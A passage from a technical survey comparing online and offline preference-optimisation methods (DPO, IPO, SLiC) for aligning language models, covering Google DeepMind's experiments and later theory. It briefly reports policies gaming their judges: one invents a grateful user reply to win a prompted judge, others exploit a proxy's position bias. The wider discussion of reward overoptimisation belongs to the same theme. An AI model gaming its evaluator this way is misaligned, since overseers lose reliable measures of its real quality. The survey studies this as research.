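The theory is about how fast training converges, and a faster sampler converges to the same policy. With the proxy in the worked example, it would take fewer steps to reach a policy that writes C 56% of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately treat their reward model as the true reward, so their results can't show whether the gold reward would improve too.

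### A fixed or a refreshed reference

Line 10 of the loop, the optional reference refresh, has a large effect on how far the policy can drift. With a fixed reference and sampled labels, the policy stops at the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the policy reaches this optimum and then becomes the new reference, a second round of training multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $n$ such rounds, the policy is the original reference reweighted by $e^{nr/\beta}$, so refreshing the reference $n - 1$ times has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. Sampled labels still give each round a finite endpoint, but each refresh moves that endpoint further from the original reference. In the worked example with $\beta = 4$, four rounds lead to the $\beta = 1$ policy, with gold reward 0.74, and after 16 rounds C has 99.9% of the probability.

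Chen and colleagues analyse the options between these extremes. Their reference in each round is a blend of the current policy and a fixed base policy, proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ gives a fixed reference and $\alpha = 1$ a fully refreshed one. They work mainly with IPO, whose optimum has a simple formula, and reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. If the preferences have a consistent order and $\alpha = 1$, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. For any $\alpha$ below 1, the log probability ratio between two adjacent responses in the ranking stays within about $1/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ of its value under the base policy. At $\alpha = 0.9$, this allows ten times as much movement as a fixed reference, which may be hard to tell from collapse in practice.

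They also show that a judge with circular preferences can make the policy cycle without converging, especially when $\alpha$ is large or the regularisation is weak. This can happen when the judge is a language model that compares two responses at a time, but not when it is a reward model that gives each response a single score.

To check the theory, Chen and colleagues built about 5,000 small preference tables from human ratings, each with four responses, and ran the updates for 3,000 rounds. Variety fell almost to zero as $\alpha$ increased or the regularisation weakened. These calculations solved each round exactly and involved no language model. A real run makes only a limited number of noisy updates between refreshes, so it may end far from these endpoints. Researchers at Meta and Mila have measured how refreshing the generator and the reference affects actual training.

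## Google DeepMind's first online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC

Running DPO, IPO and SLiC on new pairs at every update goes back to two papers that Google DeepMind researchers published in early 2024, each covering all three losses. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a prompted language model to label the pairs. A month later, in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a preference model trained on human comparisons.

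According to Guo and colleagues, two methods from 2023, iterative DPO and a rejection-sampling method called RSO, already used a reward model to give feedback on newly sampled responses. But later writers tend to start with the DeepMind work. For example, the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) introduces online DPO through Guo and colleagues' method.

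### Labels from a prompted language model

Human labels were impractical because Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates, or some 256,000 samples, before a policy's behaviour visibly changed. They instead used PaLM 2-L, the large version of a Google language model from 2023. They gave it a description of a good response and the two candidates, and told it to answer "1" or "2". The probability of each answer served as a preference score. Because the model's choice depended partly on which response came first, they queried it in both orders and averaged the scores. They then labelled the higher-scoring response the winner, which makes these hard labels.

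The policy started as a supervised fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a much smaller model from the same family. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies, the last two in dialogues collected by Anthropic. The offline runs used the human-labelled pairs that came with each dataset. Human raters then compared the best online checkpoint with the best offline one.

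| Loss and task | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Quality out of 5, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| IPO, TL;DR | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
| SLiC, TL;DR | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

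These raters did not label the online pairs, so this is the most trustworthy evidence in either paper. The samples look small, though. The first row is consistent with 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses, and the IPO row with just 54 comparisons. These samples are large enough to show which side won, but not to rank the three loss functions.

Guo and colleagues also tracked the TL;DR runs for about 12,000 steps, using Gemini Pro, another Google model, as the evaluator. Offline DPO improved quickly, but its win rate against the starting checkpoint dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO overtook it after about 4,000 steps and kept improving. Guo and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting to the fixed preference pairs. The drop can't explain the human results, because the raters judged outputs from the best checkpoint of each run.

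Gemini Pro did not label any training pairs, so it is a reasonably independent evaluator. But it comes from the same company as the labeller and received much the same prompts, so the two models could easily share a bias. Each agreed with human preferences about 70% of the time. Guo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2-L and saw the same pattern, but for online DPO that curve only measures proxy reward, because PaLM 2-L was also the labeller.

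### How much the labeller mattered

The online runs used fresher responses than the offline runs, but they also used PaLM 2-L instead of people to label the pairs. Guo and colleagues tested smaller annotators on TL;DR, and the results suggest that much of the gain came from the labeller.

They also compared online DPO with two reinforcement learning baselines. They trained the reward model on the human pairs for the RLHF baseline and on labels from PaLM 2-L for the RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) baseline. The table shows online DPO's win rate against each alternative, with Gemini Pro as the judge.

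| Annotator for online DPO | Against starting checkpoint | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With either of the smaller annotators, online DPO lost to offline DPO. Human raters scored online DPO with the XS annotator (3.41) just below offline DPO (3.46) and about level with RLHF (3.38). Fresh samples were therefore not enough to beat human labels on older responses. On the helpfulness task, however, with PaLM 2-S as the policy, online DPO with the XS annotator beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. Isolating the effect of fresh samples would require the same labeller for both runs, as in later comparisons at equal drift.

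The comparison with reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Human raters who saw summaries from all four methods preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties. Online DPO wrote longer responses, which raters often like, but it also scored higher than the others among responses of similar length.

Guo and colleagues argue that online DPO and RLAIF differ only in the learning procedure, because PaLM 2-L supplied the feedback for both. But online DPO used PaLM 2-L's labels directly, while RLAIF used a reward model trained to imitate PaLM 2-L. To address this difference, they also ran online DPO with the RLAIF reward model labelling the pairs. This version beat RLAIF, by a margin they don't report, but won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L's labels. Gemini Pro was again the evaluator.

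So direct access to the better labeller clearly helped, and the DPO loss may have helped too. Reinforcement learning also benefits from this access. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), whose training recipe Guo and colleagues followed, reports that taking rewards directly from a prompted model works better than first training a reward model on that model's labels.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the frozen reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses used to train the reward model. That is plausible, but a reward model that matched PaLM 2-L's preferences poorly from the start would give the same result. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the reward model's accuracy on samples from successive policy checkpoints.

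### A prompted judge as the proxy

A prompted judge relies on a large model's general abilities and on written criteria, whereas a trained reward model depends on a fixed set of comparisons. Developers can change the judge's criteria by editing the prompt, without new labels or retraining.

Guo and colleagues prompted PaLM 2-L to favour responses that were "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". The policy's average response fell from about 120 tokens to 90 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Human quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, but even the shortest version scored above the starting checkpoint (3.19).

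Comparing every pair of $K$ responses in both orders takes a pairwise judge $K(K-1)$ passes, whereas a reward model, which is usually much smaller, can score them in $K$ passes. Pairwise choices can also be circular. Asking the judge to score each response instead can avoid both problems. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, found that a model's scores agreed with people more often than its pairwise choices did.

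A policy can also exploit a prompted judge. In Guo and colleagues' early experiments, the policy tended to continue the conversation by inventing a grateful reply from the user. They added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to treat such responses as unhelpful, and the behaviour stopped. Correcting a trained reward model would probably have required new comparisons, and either fix depends on someone noticing the problem.

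### Online IPO as a game against oneself

Calandriello and colleagues labelled their pairs with a trained preference model, which estimates the probability $p(y\succ y')$ that a person would prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ for a given prompt. They weighted the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$ instead of using hard labels.

Their main theoretical result connects online IPO to a game that Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of two players chooses a policy, and the preference model compares their responses. Player 1 receives

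$$p(\pi_1\succ\pi_2) - \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$ is the average probability that player 1's response wins. Player 2's payoff has the same form with the roles swapped. Each player therefore wants to win without drifting far from the reference.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one, and because the game is symmetric, both players use the same policy. Without the KL terms, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. With the KL terms, this is guaranteed only against policies that have drifted no further from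 the reference policy than the equilibrium policy has. In both cases, wins are determined by the preference model, so the guarantee concerns proxy reward.

The argument that online IPO has its stationary point at this equilibrium takes three steps.

1. If the pairs come from a fixed distribution $\mu$, IPO's optimum is $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\tau}$, where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. This policy is the best response to an opponent who always plays $\mu$.

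2. In online IPO, the current policy takes the place of $\mu$. Training can only come to rest at a policy that is optimal for pairs drawn from itself: $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$.

3. Such a policy is the best response to itself. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is the Nash equilibrium.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, IPO with pairs from the current policy and $\tau = 1$ ended at probabilities of 0.38, 0.46 and 0.16. Against responses sampled from that policy, A wins 19% of the time, B 61% and C 92%, counting a tie as half a win. Multiplying the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 by $e^{0.19}$, $e^{0.61}$ and $e^{0.92}$ and rescaling gives the same three probabilities.

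Calandriello and colleagues also show that the average update matches self-play, in which a policy trains against a frozen copy of itself. Write $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. For one pair, the gradient of the weighted IPO loss is

$$2\Big[h(y)-h(y')-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\big)\Big]\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')\big]$$

Because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples, the average step is, up to a constant factor,

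$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(p(y\succ\pi)-\tau h(y)\big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary policy-gradient update whose reward is the response's win rate against the current policy, minus a KL penalty. The same response therefore gets a lower reward as the policy improves. Online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in each pair, while the usual self-play update adjusts only one. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which adjusting both makes the gradient less noisy.

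Online DPO does not share this equilibrium and, under Bradley-Terry preferences, can settle at the KL-regularised optimum instead. The difference can be large. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, one is preferred to the other 90% of the time, and the regularisation constant is 1. Online DPO settles on a policy that gives the better response 90% probability, while online IPO gives it about 60%.

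### Mixing in the reference policy

Training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, even though the equilibrium is a stationary point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that for online IPO, the average of all the policies from training converges, but the latest policy can circle the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised version of the update converges, but its speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response, which is practically zero for a language model.

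Calandriello and colleagues' second method, IPO-MD, borrows a mixture policy from Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues whose latest policy provably converges. IPO-MD samples both responses in a pair from this mixture of the policy and the reference, which is proportional to $\pi^{1-\lambda}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\lambda}$. At $\lambda=0$ this is online IPO, and at $\lambda=1$ all samples come from the reference. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the samples are at least slightly off-policy.

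Sampling whole responses directly from this mixture is infeasible, so the implementation mixes the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. For example, if the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reference gives them 10% and 90%, then at $\lambda=0.125$ the sampler uses 84% and 16%.

IPO-MD changes the endpoint only a little. At its stationary point, the exact mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the same game with $\tau$ replaced by $\tau/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.125$, the best value in the experiments, this raises $\tau$ by 14%.

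A later test suggests that the choice of sampler matters. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) compared several online methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The best checkpoint of Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO beat the reference policy 66.8% of the time. A variant that sampled more varied pairs at high temperature reached 72.8%. EGPO, which takes a lookahead step before each update, reached 77.4%. The same preference model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so these figures measure how well each method optimised its proxy.

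### The summarisation results

Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on summarisation, using a 770-million-parameter T5X policy and a 3-billion-parameter T5X preference model. They trained the preference model on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries but trained the policies on news articles, so the preference model was labelling text outside its training distribution. The reinforcement learning (RL) baseline was a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty and a learned reward model, not PPO.

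PaLM 2 judged the results on 2,000 prompts per comparison, with three seeds for each method. The table gives the row method's win rate.

| Online method | Against online DPO | Against online SLiC | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| DPO | – | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| SLiC | 50.7% | – | 72.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, so the two were indistinguishable. DPO and SLiC also performed about the same. The online versions clearly beat their offline counterparts, but Calandriello and colleagues warn that the set-up strongly favours online training, because the starting checkpoint could already write good summaries.

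PaLM 2 did not label the training pairs, so this evaluation is more independent than Zhou and colleagues' test. However, PaLM 2's judgments determined which checkpoints and hyperparameters were used. The final comparison used different prompts, which rules out tuning to particular articles. The choices may still have been tuned to PaLM 2's general preferences, and no human raters checked for this.

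The best regularisation constants were 1 for IPO, 5 for DPO and 10 for SLiC. These values are not directly comparable, because $\tau$ affects each loss differently. With weighted labels, the log-ratio gap that minimises the loss for a single pair is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$ for IPO, $\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for DPO, and $1/\tau$ for SLiC whenever $p$ is above one half.

| Preference probability | IPO, $\tau=1$ | DPO, $\tau=5$ | SLiC, $\tau=10$ |
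|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The tuned versions of IPO and DPO have almost the same target gap until the preference model is nearly certain, when DPO's becomes much larger. IPO's advantage might therefore come from limiting the effect of overconfident labels, though the experiment doesn't test this. SLiC did best at the strongest regularisation tested, so it might improve with more. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and hard labels, so their version was far less regularised.

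The large margins over the RL baseline deserve the most caution. Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline by comparing six values of $\tau$ after 10,000 steps. For online IPO, DPO and SLiC, they tried five values of $\tau$ and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 30,000, which gives about 75 candidates per method. For each method, they then picked the candidate that did best against the RL baseline.

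Munos and colleagues had earlier compared self-play with reinforcement learning on summarisation, also with PaLM 2 as the judge and with little tuning of either method. Reinforcement learning won 51.1% of the time. Online IPO has the same average update as self-play, so its 79.1% win rate can't come from the objective alone. Less noisy gradients may explain some of the difference, but Munos and colleagues point to the separate tuning of each method.

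## Online against offline training from the same preference data

Guo and colleagues' online runs differed from their offline runs in both the responses and the labeller. A cleaner comparison fits the reward model to the same pairs that offline DPO trains on. Any benefit from online training is then puzzling, because the dataset already holds every human judgement and the reward model labels new responses based on what it learned there. By the data-processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever produced it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the environment returns a true reward for each new attempt.

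*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that offline DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same functions. Reward-model training and DPO then minimise the same loss on the same pairs, so they learn the same function. Reinforcement learning looks for the best policy under that function, which DPO has already found. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and, when there is a reference policy, that the policy network can represent the optimum.

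If online training does better in practice, one of these assumptions must be false. The two networks may extrapolate differently from the same pairs to unlabelled responses.

### Offline training overoptimises without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested in 2024 whether offline DPO overoptimises despite having no learned reward model to exploit. Using the Reddit summarisation data, they trained three open Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of $\beta$ each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

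As drift grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Weakly regularised runs mostly peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse as drift kept growing. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept drift lowest, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation.

Training statistics were little help in predicting a low win rate. Within each model size, how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred response had no clear relationship with the win rate.

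Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset contains two comparisons of the first two responses, with one win each. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so it is lowest whenever they are equally likely. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, although the dataset contains no comparisons involving the third response. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

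An online run would soon sample that third response, and the proxy would score it. The score contains no new human information and may be wrong, but it replaces an accident of training with a prediction based on the labelled pairs. Whether this helps depends on how well the proxy extrapolates. Rafailov and colleagues ran no online comparison, so their results establish only the offline baseline.

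### The gap at equal drift

At Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training from the same preference data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons, treated it as the gold judge, and used it to relabel the original pairs. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a 770-million-parameter proxy model on the same relabelled pairs, then used it to label the policy's own samples at every update.

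Both policies had 770 million parameters, started from the same checkpoint and used the IPO loss with hard labels. The gold model compared each policy with a fixed opponent, which had been trained online on the gold model's labels.

The offline side had two advantages. Its labels came directly from the gold model, while the online side used an imitation of that model. Tang and colleagues also pooled offline runs with different learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, but used only one setting for online training, although that setting came from earlier work with extensive tuning on summarisation.

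The experiments used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. On all four, the gold win rate rose and then fell as drift increased. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given drift, and it reached a higher peak. The differences between peaks were largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Comparing peaks doesn't depend on KL, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had warned is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods.

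The proxy here came from the same model family as the gold judge and was trained on that judge's labels, so it may have been unusually good. Even so, Tang and colleagues found that online training could exploit the proxy's slight bias towards one position in the pair, so they had to score every pair in both orders. With a weak enough proxy, online training can do worse than offline training, as it did in NVIDIA's experiment with a true and a learned judge.

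### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the online advantage.

An online policy changes as it trains, so its responses cover a wider range than a fixed dataset. To test whether this matters, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its proxy label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online result.

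This is the most informative experiment in the paper. The shuffled data contained the same responses and proxy labels as the online run, so neither the variety of responses nor the information in the proxy's labels can explain the whole gap. It also matters that the policy trains on each pair when it would generate similar responses.

Low-quality responses in the offline pairs do not seem to explain why offline training did worse. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting checkpoint. In theory, the optimal IPO policy should beat the policy that wrote the data, but that prediction relies on the data covering every possible response. A strong policy's samples cover a narrow range of responses that the starting checkpoint rarely produces.

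Two more datasets helped separate the effect of response quality from that of similarity to the starting checkpoint's output. The first matched responses from the starting checkpoint with responses from the online policy after 800 steps. The second matched responses from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps, so its responses were better but less like the starting checkpoint's. The first dataset worked better. The original pairs, which were also close to what the starting checkpoint would write, were hard to improve on. Pan and colleagues found that better preferred responses help offline DPO, but this benefit seems limited when both responses are far from what the policy writes.

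**Classification accuracy.** The proxy was better than the offline policy's implicit reward at picking the response the gold model preferred. On the proxy's training pairs, its accuracy was about 70% to 90%, while the offline policy's peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also more accurate on the online policy's samples, though its accuracy fell as the policy drifted.

The online policies wrote better responses even though they classified the original preference pairs less accurately. Their accuracy stayed just below 50%, while the offline policies reached 60% to 70%. The probability of the preferred responses in those pairs fell in every kind of run, and most in the offline runs. The offline policies had learned to rank the pairs largely by making the preferred responses unlikely and the rejected ones even less likely.

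Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with plain fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, and online training still did better than offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. With this loss, however, training on shuffled data from the online run worked about as well as the online run.

The order of the pairs therefore seems to matter mainly for losses with a term that lowers the probability of the rejected response. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses has no such term. A plausible reason for the difference is that lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer generates does little to change its output and may have side effects elsewhere.

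**Model size.** Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. On two of the three tasks they tested, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank considerably as the policies got larger. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly, and it is unclear from these experiments whether it would close with even larger policies.

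Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is essential, mostly by ruling out other explanations. They do not explain why labels derived from old data become more useful when attached to fresh samples.

### Changing only the training samples

Swamy and colleagues looked for that reason by using DPO for both online and offline training, since comparing PPO with offline DPO changes the optimiser and the samples together. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries.

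The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with only one linear layer added, and was trained on the same preference pairs. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. DPO then trained on these pairs with the same hyperparameters and number of updates as the offline runs. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts, with three training seeds.

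The online version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed roughly the same when Swamy and colleagues used smaller and smaller fractions of the human data. They also took a policy that had finished offline DPO, sampled from it, and improved it further using a reward model trained on the same comparisons. This worked better than a second pass of offline DPO.

Three details limit what one can infer from this:

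- Swamy and colleagues call the method online DPO, but the policy generated all its samples once, before the first update. Strictly, this is offline training on samples that are on-policy only at the start.
- The source of the responses was not the only change to the pairs. Taking the best and worst of 25 also gives a larger difference in quality than an ordinary human-labelled pair.
- In the runs that continued from offline DPO, the reference policy moved to the new starting point, which allows more total drift. The second pass of offline DPO kept the original reference. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, because both sides used the same reference.

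Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations. One was that on-policy samples only make optimisation easier. In that case more samples should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. Another was that reward models benefit more from varied data than policies do. To test this, they replaced the human comparisons with pairs sampled only from the starting checkpoint and labelled by GPT-4o. Continuing to train the offline DPO policy online still improved it, but online training from the starting checkpoint only matched offline DPO.

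### The generation-verification account

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, someone can check a path through a maze just by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze they have to know which way to turn at every junction.

For language models, the difference appears at the level of tokens. A reward model gives one score $r(\xi)$ to a finished response $\xi$. A policy needs a probability for every next token, and the right probability depends on everything that could follow. In the simplest case, with $\beta = 1$ and a penalty for low variety instead of a reference policy, the optimal policy picks token $a$ after partial text $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

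$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{r(\xi)}$$

Computing $Q$ from the reward $r$ requires summing over all possible continuations, which is the hard part of reinforcement learning. DPO has to learn the equivalent of $Q$ directly from the preference pairs, even when $r$ is simple.

This offers a way around the theorem. Even if the two networks can represent the same functions, neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Reward modelling can therefore find a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that restricting the offline search in the same way would make the two methods agree again, provided the networks can represent the solutions.

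Several results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained as classifiers on the same data, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many samples. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked about as well as those the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network.

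The account also implies that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** They cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5, so that writing involved almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. A round of online DPO after offline DPO then added about 1 point at most.
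- **Overlap with a hidden reference.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To judge by this metric, a model would have to know the human summary, in which case it could simply copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement over offline DPO, although another offline pass raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

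### Objections to the account

Both results could have other explanations. There are far fewer possible five-token responses, so the offline pairs cover much more of what the policy might write, and the gap should also shrink if poor coverage causes it. ROUGE-L scores depend on which words the human chose, which can't be inferred from the prompt. A reward model therefore can't learn to predict the scores well for new summaries, and online training with an inaccurate proxy shouldn't help much, regardless of whether judging summaries is easier than writing them.

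The results with GPT-4o-labelled pairs also fit poorly with Swamy and colleagues' account. They expect the same online advantage whenever the task stays the same, because judging is easier than writing. But the online advantage from the starting checkpoint disappeared when the offline pairs also came from that checkpoint. Tang and colleagues' explanation fits this better, because online and offline training were then using equally familiar responses. The further gain from sampling the offline DPO policy fits either explanation.

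These experiments also don't measure how simple a reward function is. A small reward model might match a large one because the task is simple or because the large one can't learn anything more from 93,000 noisy comparisons. The account also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but the gap stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset may be far too small for the effect to appear. That is possible, but if so, the experiment doesn't test the prediction. They describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

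The shuffling experiment suggests that a good verifier explains at most part of online training's advantage. The policy trained on shuffled data used the proxy's labels, but with the IPO loss it still did poorly on most datasets. The two studies are consistent if the reward model extrapolates better than the policy, but its labels improve training only when the labeled responses are close to what the policy currently generates. Swamy and colleagues' single batch met this condition at the start of training, and their low learning rate probably helped maintain it.

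### When a model cannot represent the truth

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the reward model can't represent the true reward, the policy can't represent the optimal policy, or both. It assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measures success by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

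| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and offline DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; offline and online DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | Offline DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | RLHF and offline DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
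| No | No, and one is more expressive | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

A small example explains the second row. Responses D and E each have a true reward of 1, F has a true reward of 0, and the reference policy gives all three the same probability. The policy can only represent distributions in which the log-probability of F is halfway between those of D and E. It can therefore make F rare only by strongly favouring D over E, or E over D.

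RLHF learns the correct rewards and makes this trade-off. At $\beta = 0.1$ it puts nearly all the probability on one good response and scores 0.89. For DPO, the comparisons of D with F and E with F have opposite effects that cancel, so DPO stays at the reference policy, produces F a third of the time and scores 0.67. In a version with larger rewards, online DPO ended at the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a mixed sampler designed to speed up convergence.

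Online sampling does help if the rewards are changed to 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and a policy that can make D at most $e^4$ times as likely as E. Offline DPO draws pairs from the reference policy, so comparisons of E with F, which E wins, keep appearing throughout training. The policy can't rank both D and E above F, and training settles on a probability of 59% for D. In online DPO, comparisons of E with F become rarer as D becomes more common, so training continues until D reaches 87%, the highest probability allowed. When a policy can't fit every comparison, on-policy sampling favors comparisons between the responses it is most likely to produce.

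The labels in this analysis always come from the true preferences. Online DPO beats RLHF in the fourth row partly because it receives correct labels for new responses, while RLHF uses a reward model fitted to old ones. If a frozen proxy labels the new pairs, online DPO loses that advantage. On-policy sampling may still help the policy fit the proxy on the responses it generates, but it doesn't correct the proxy's errors.

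Shi and colleagues also support the generation-verification account with a result for limited data. In their example, a response has two tokens, and the part of the reward that must be learned depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a policy can't, because its probability for the first token must also reflect what the reference policy is likely to generate next, which involves all $d$ features.

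With $n$ comparisons, a practical method gives a reward model error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the policy's error is at least of order $d/n$. The first expression is smaller only when $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$, so this bound shows an advantage for reward modelling only when data are scarce. A computationally harder method reduces the reward model's error to about $k\log d/n$, which is smaller than $d/n$ at any $n$. The example is artificial, and the reward-learning method searches specifically for sparse solutions. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model also needed less data to learn than DPO's implicit reward did.

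### Coverage that improves with every round

Even if the policy can represent the optimum, the source of the samples affects how fast training reaches it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this effect using coverage, which is how informative a policy's samples are about the choices that matter for the target policy. If the target policy often produces a response that the starting policy produces once in ten thousand samples, most pairs from the starting policy are of little use.

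In one analysis of online DPO with a fixed reference, each round fits a new policy to a fresh batch of pairs labelled by an oracle. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy lands closer to the target. Its samples then have better coverage, so the next batch gives a more accurate estimate. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches the limit set by the batch size.

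Let $C$ measure how poor the coverage could be at the start, $R$ the largest possible distance between the starting and target parameters, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labelled pairs needed are

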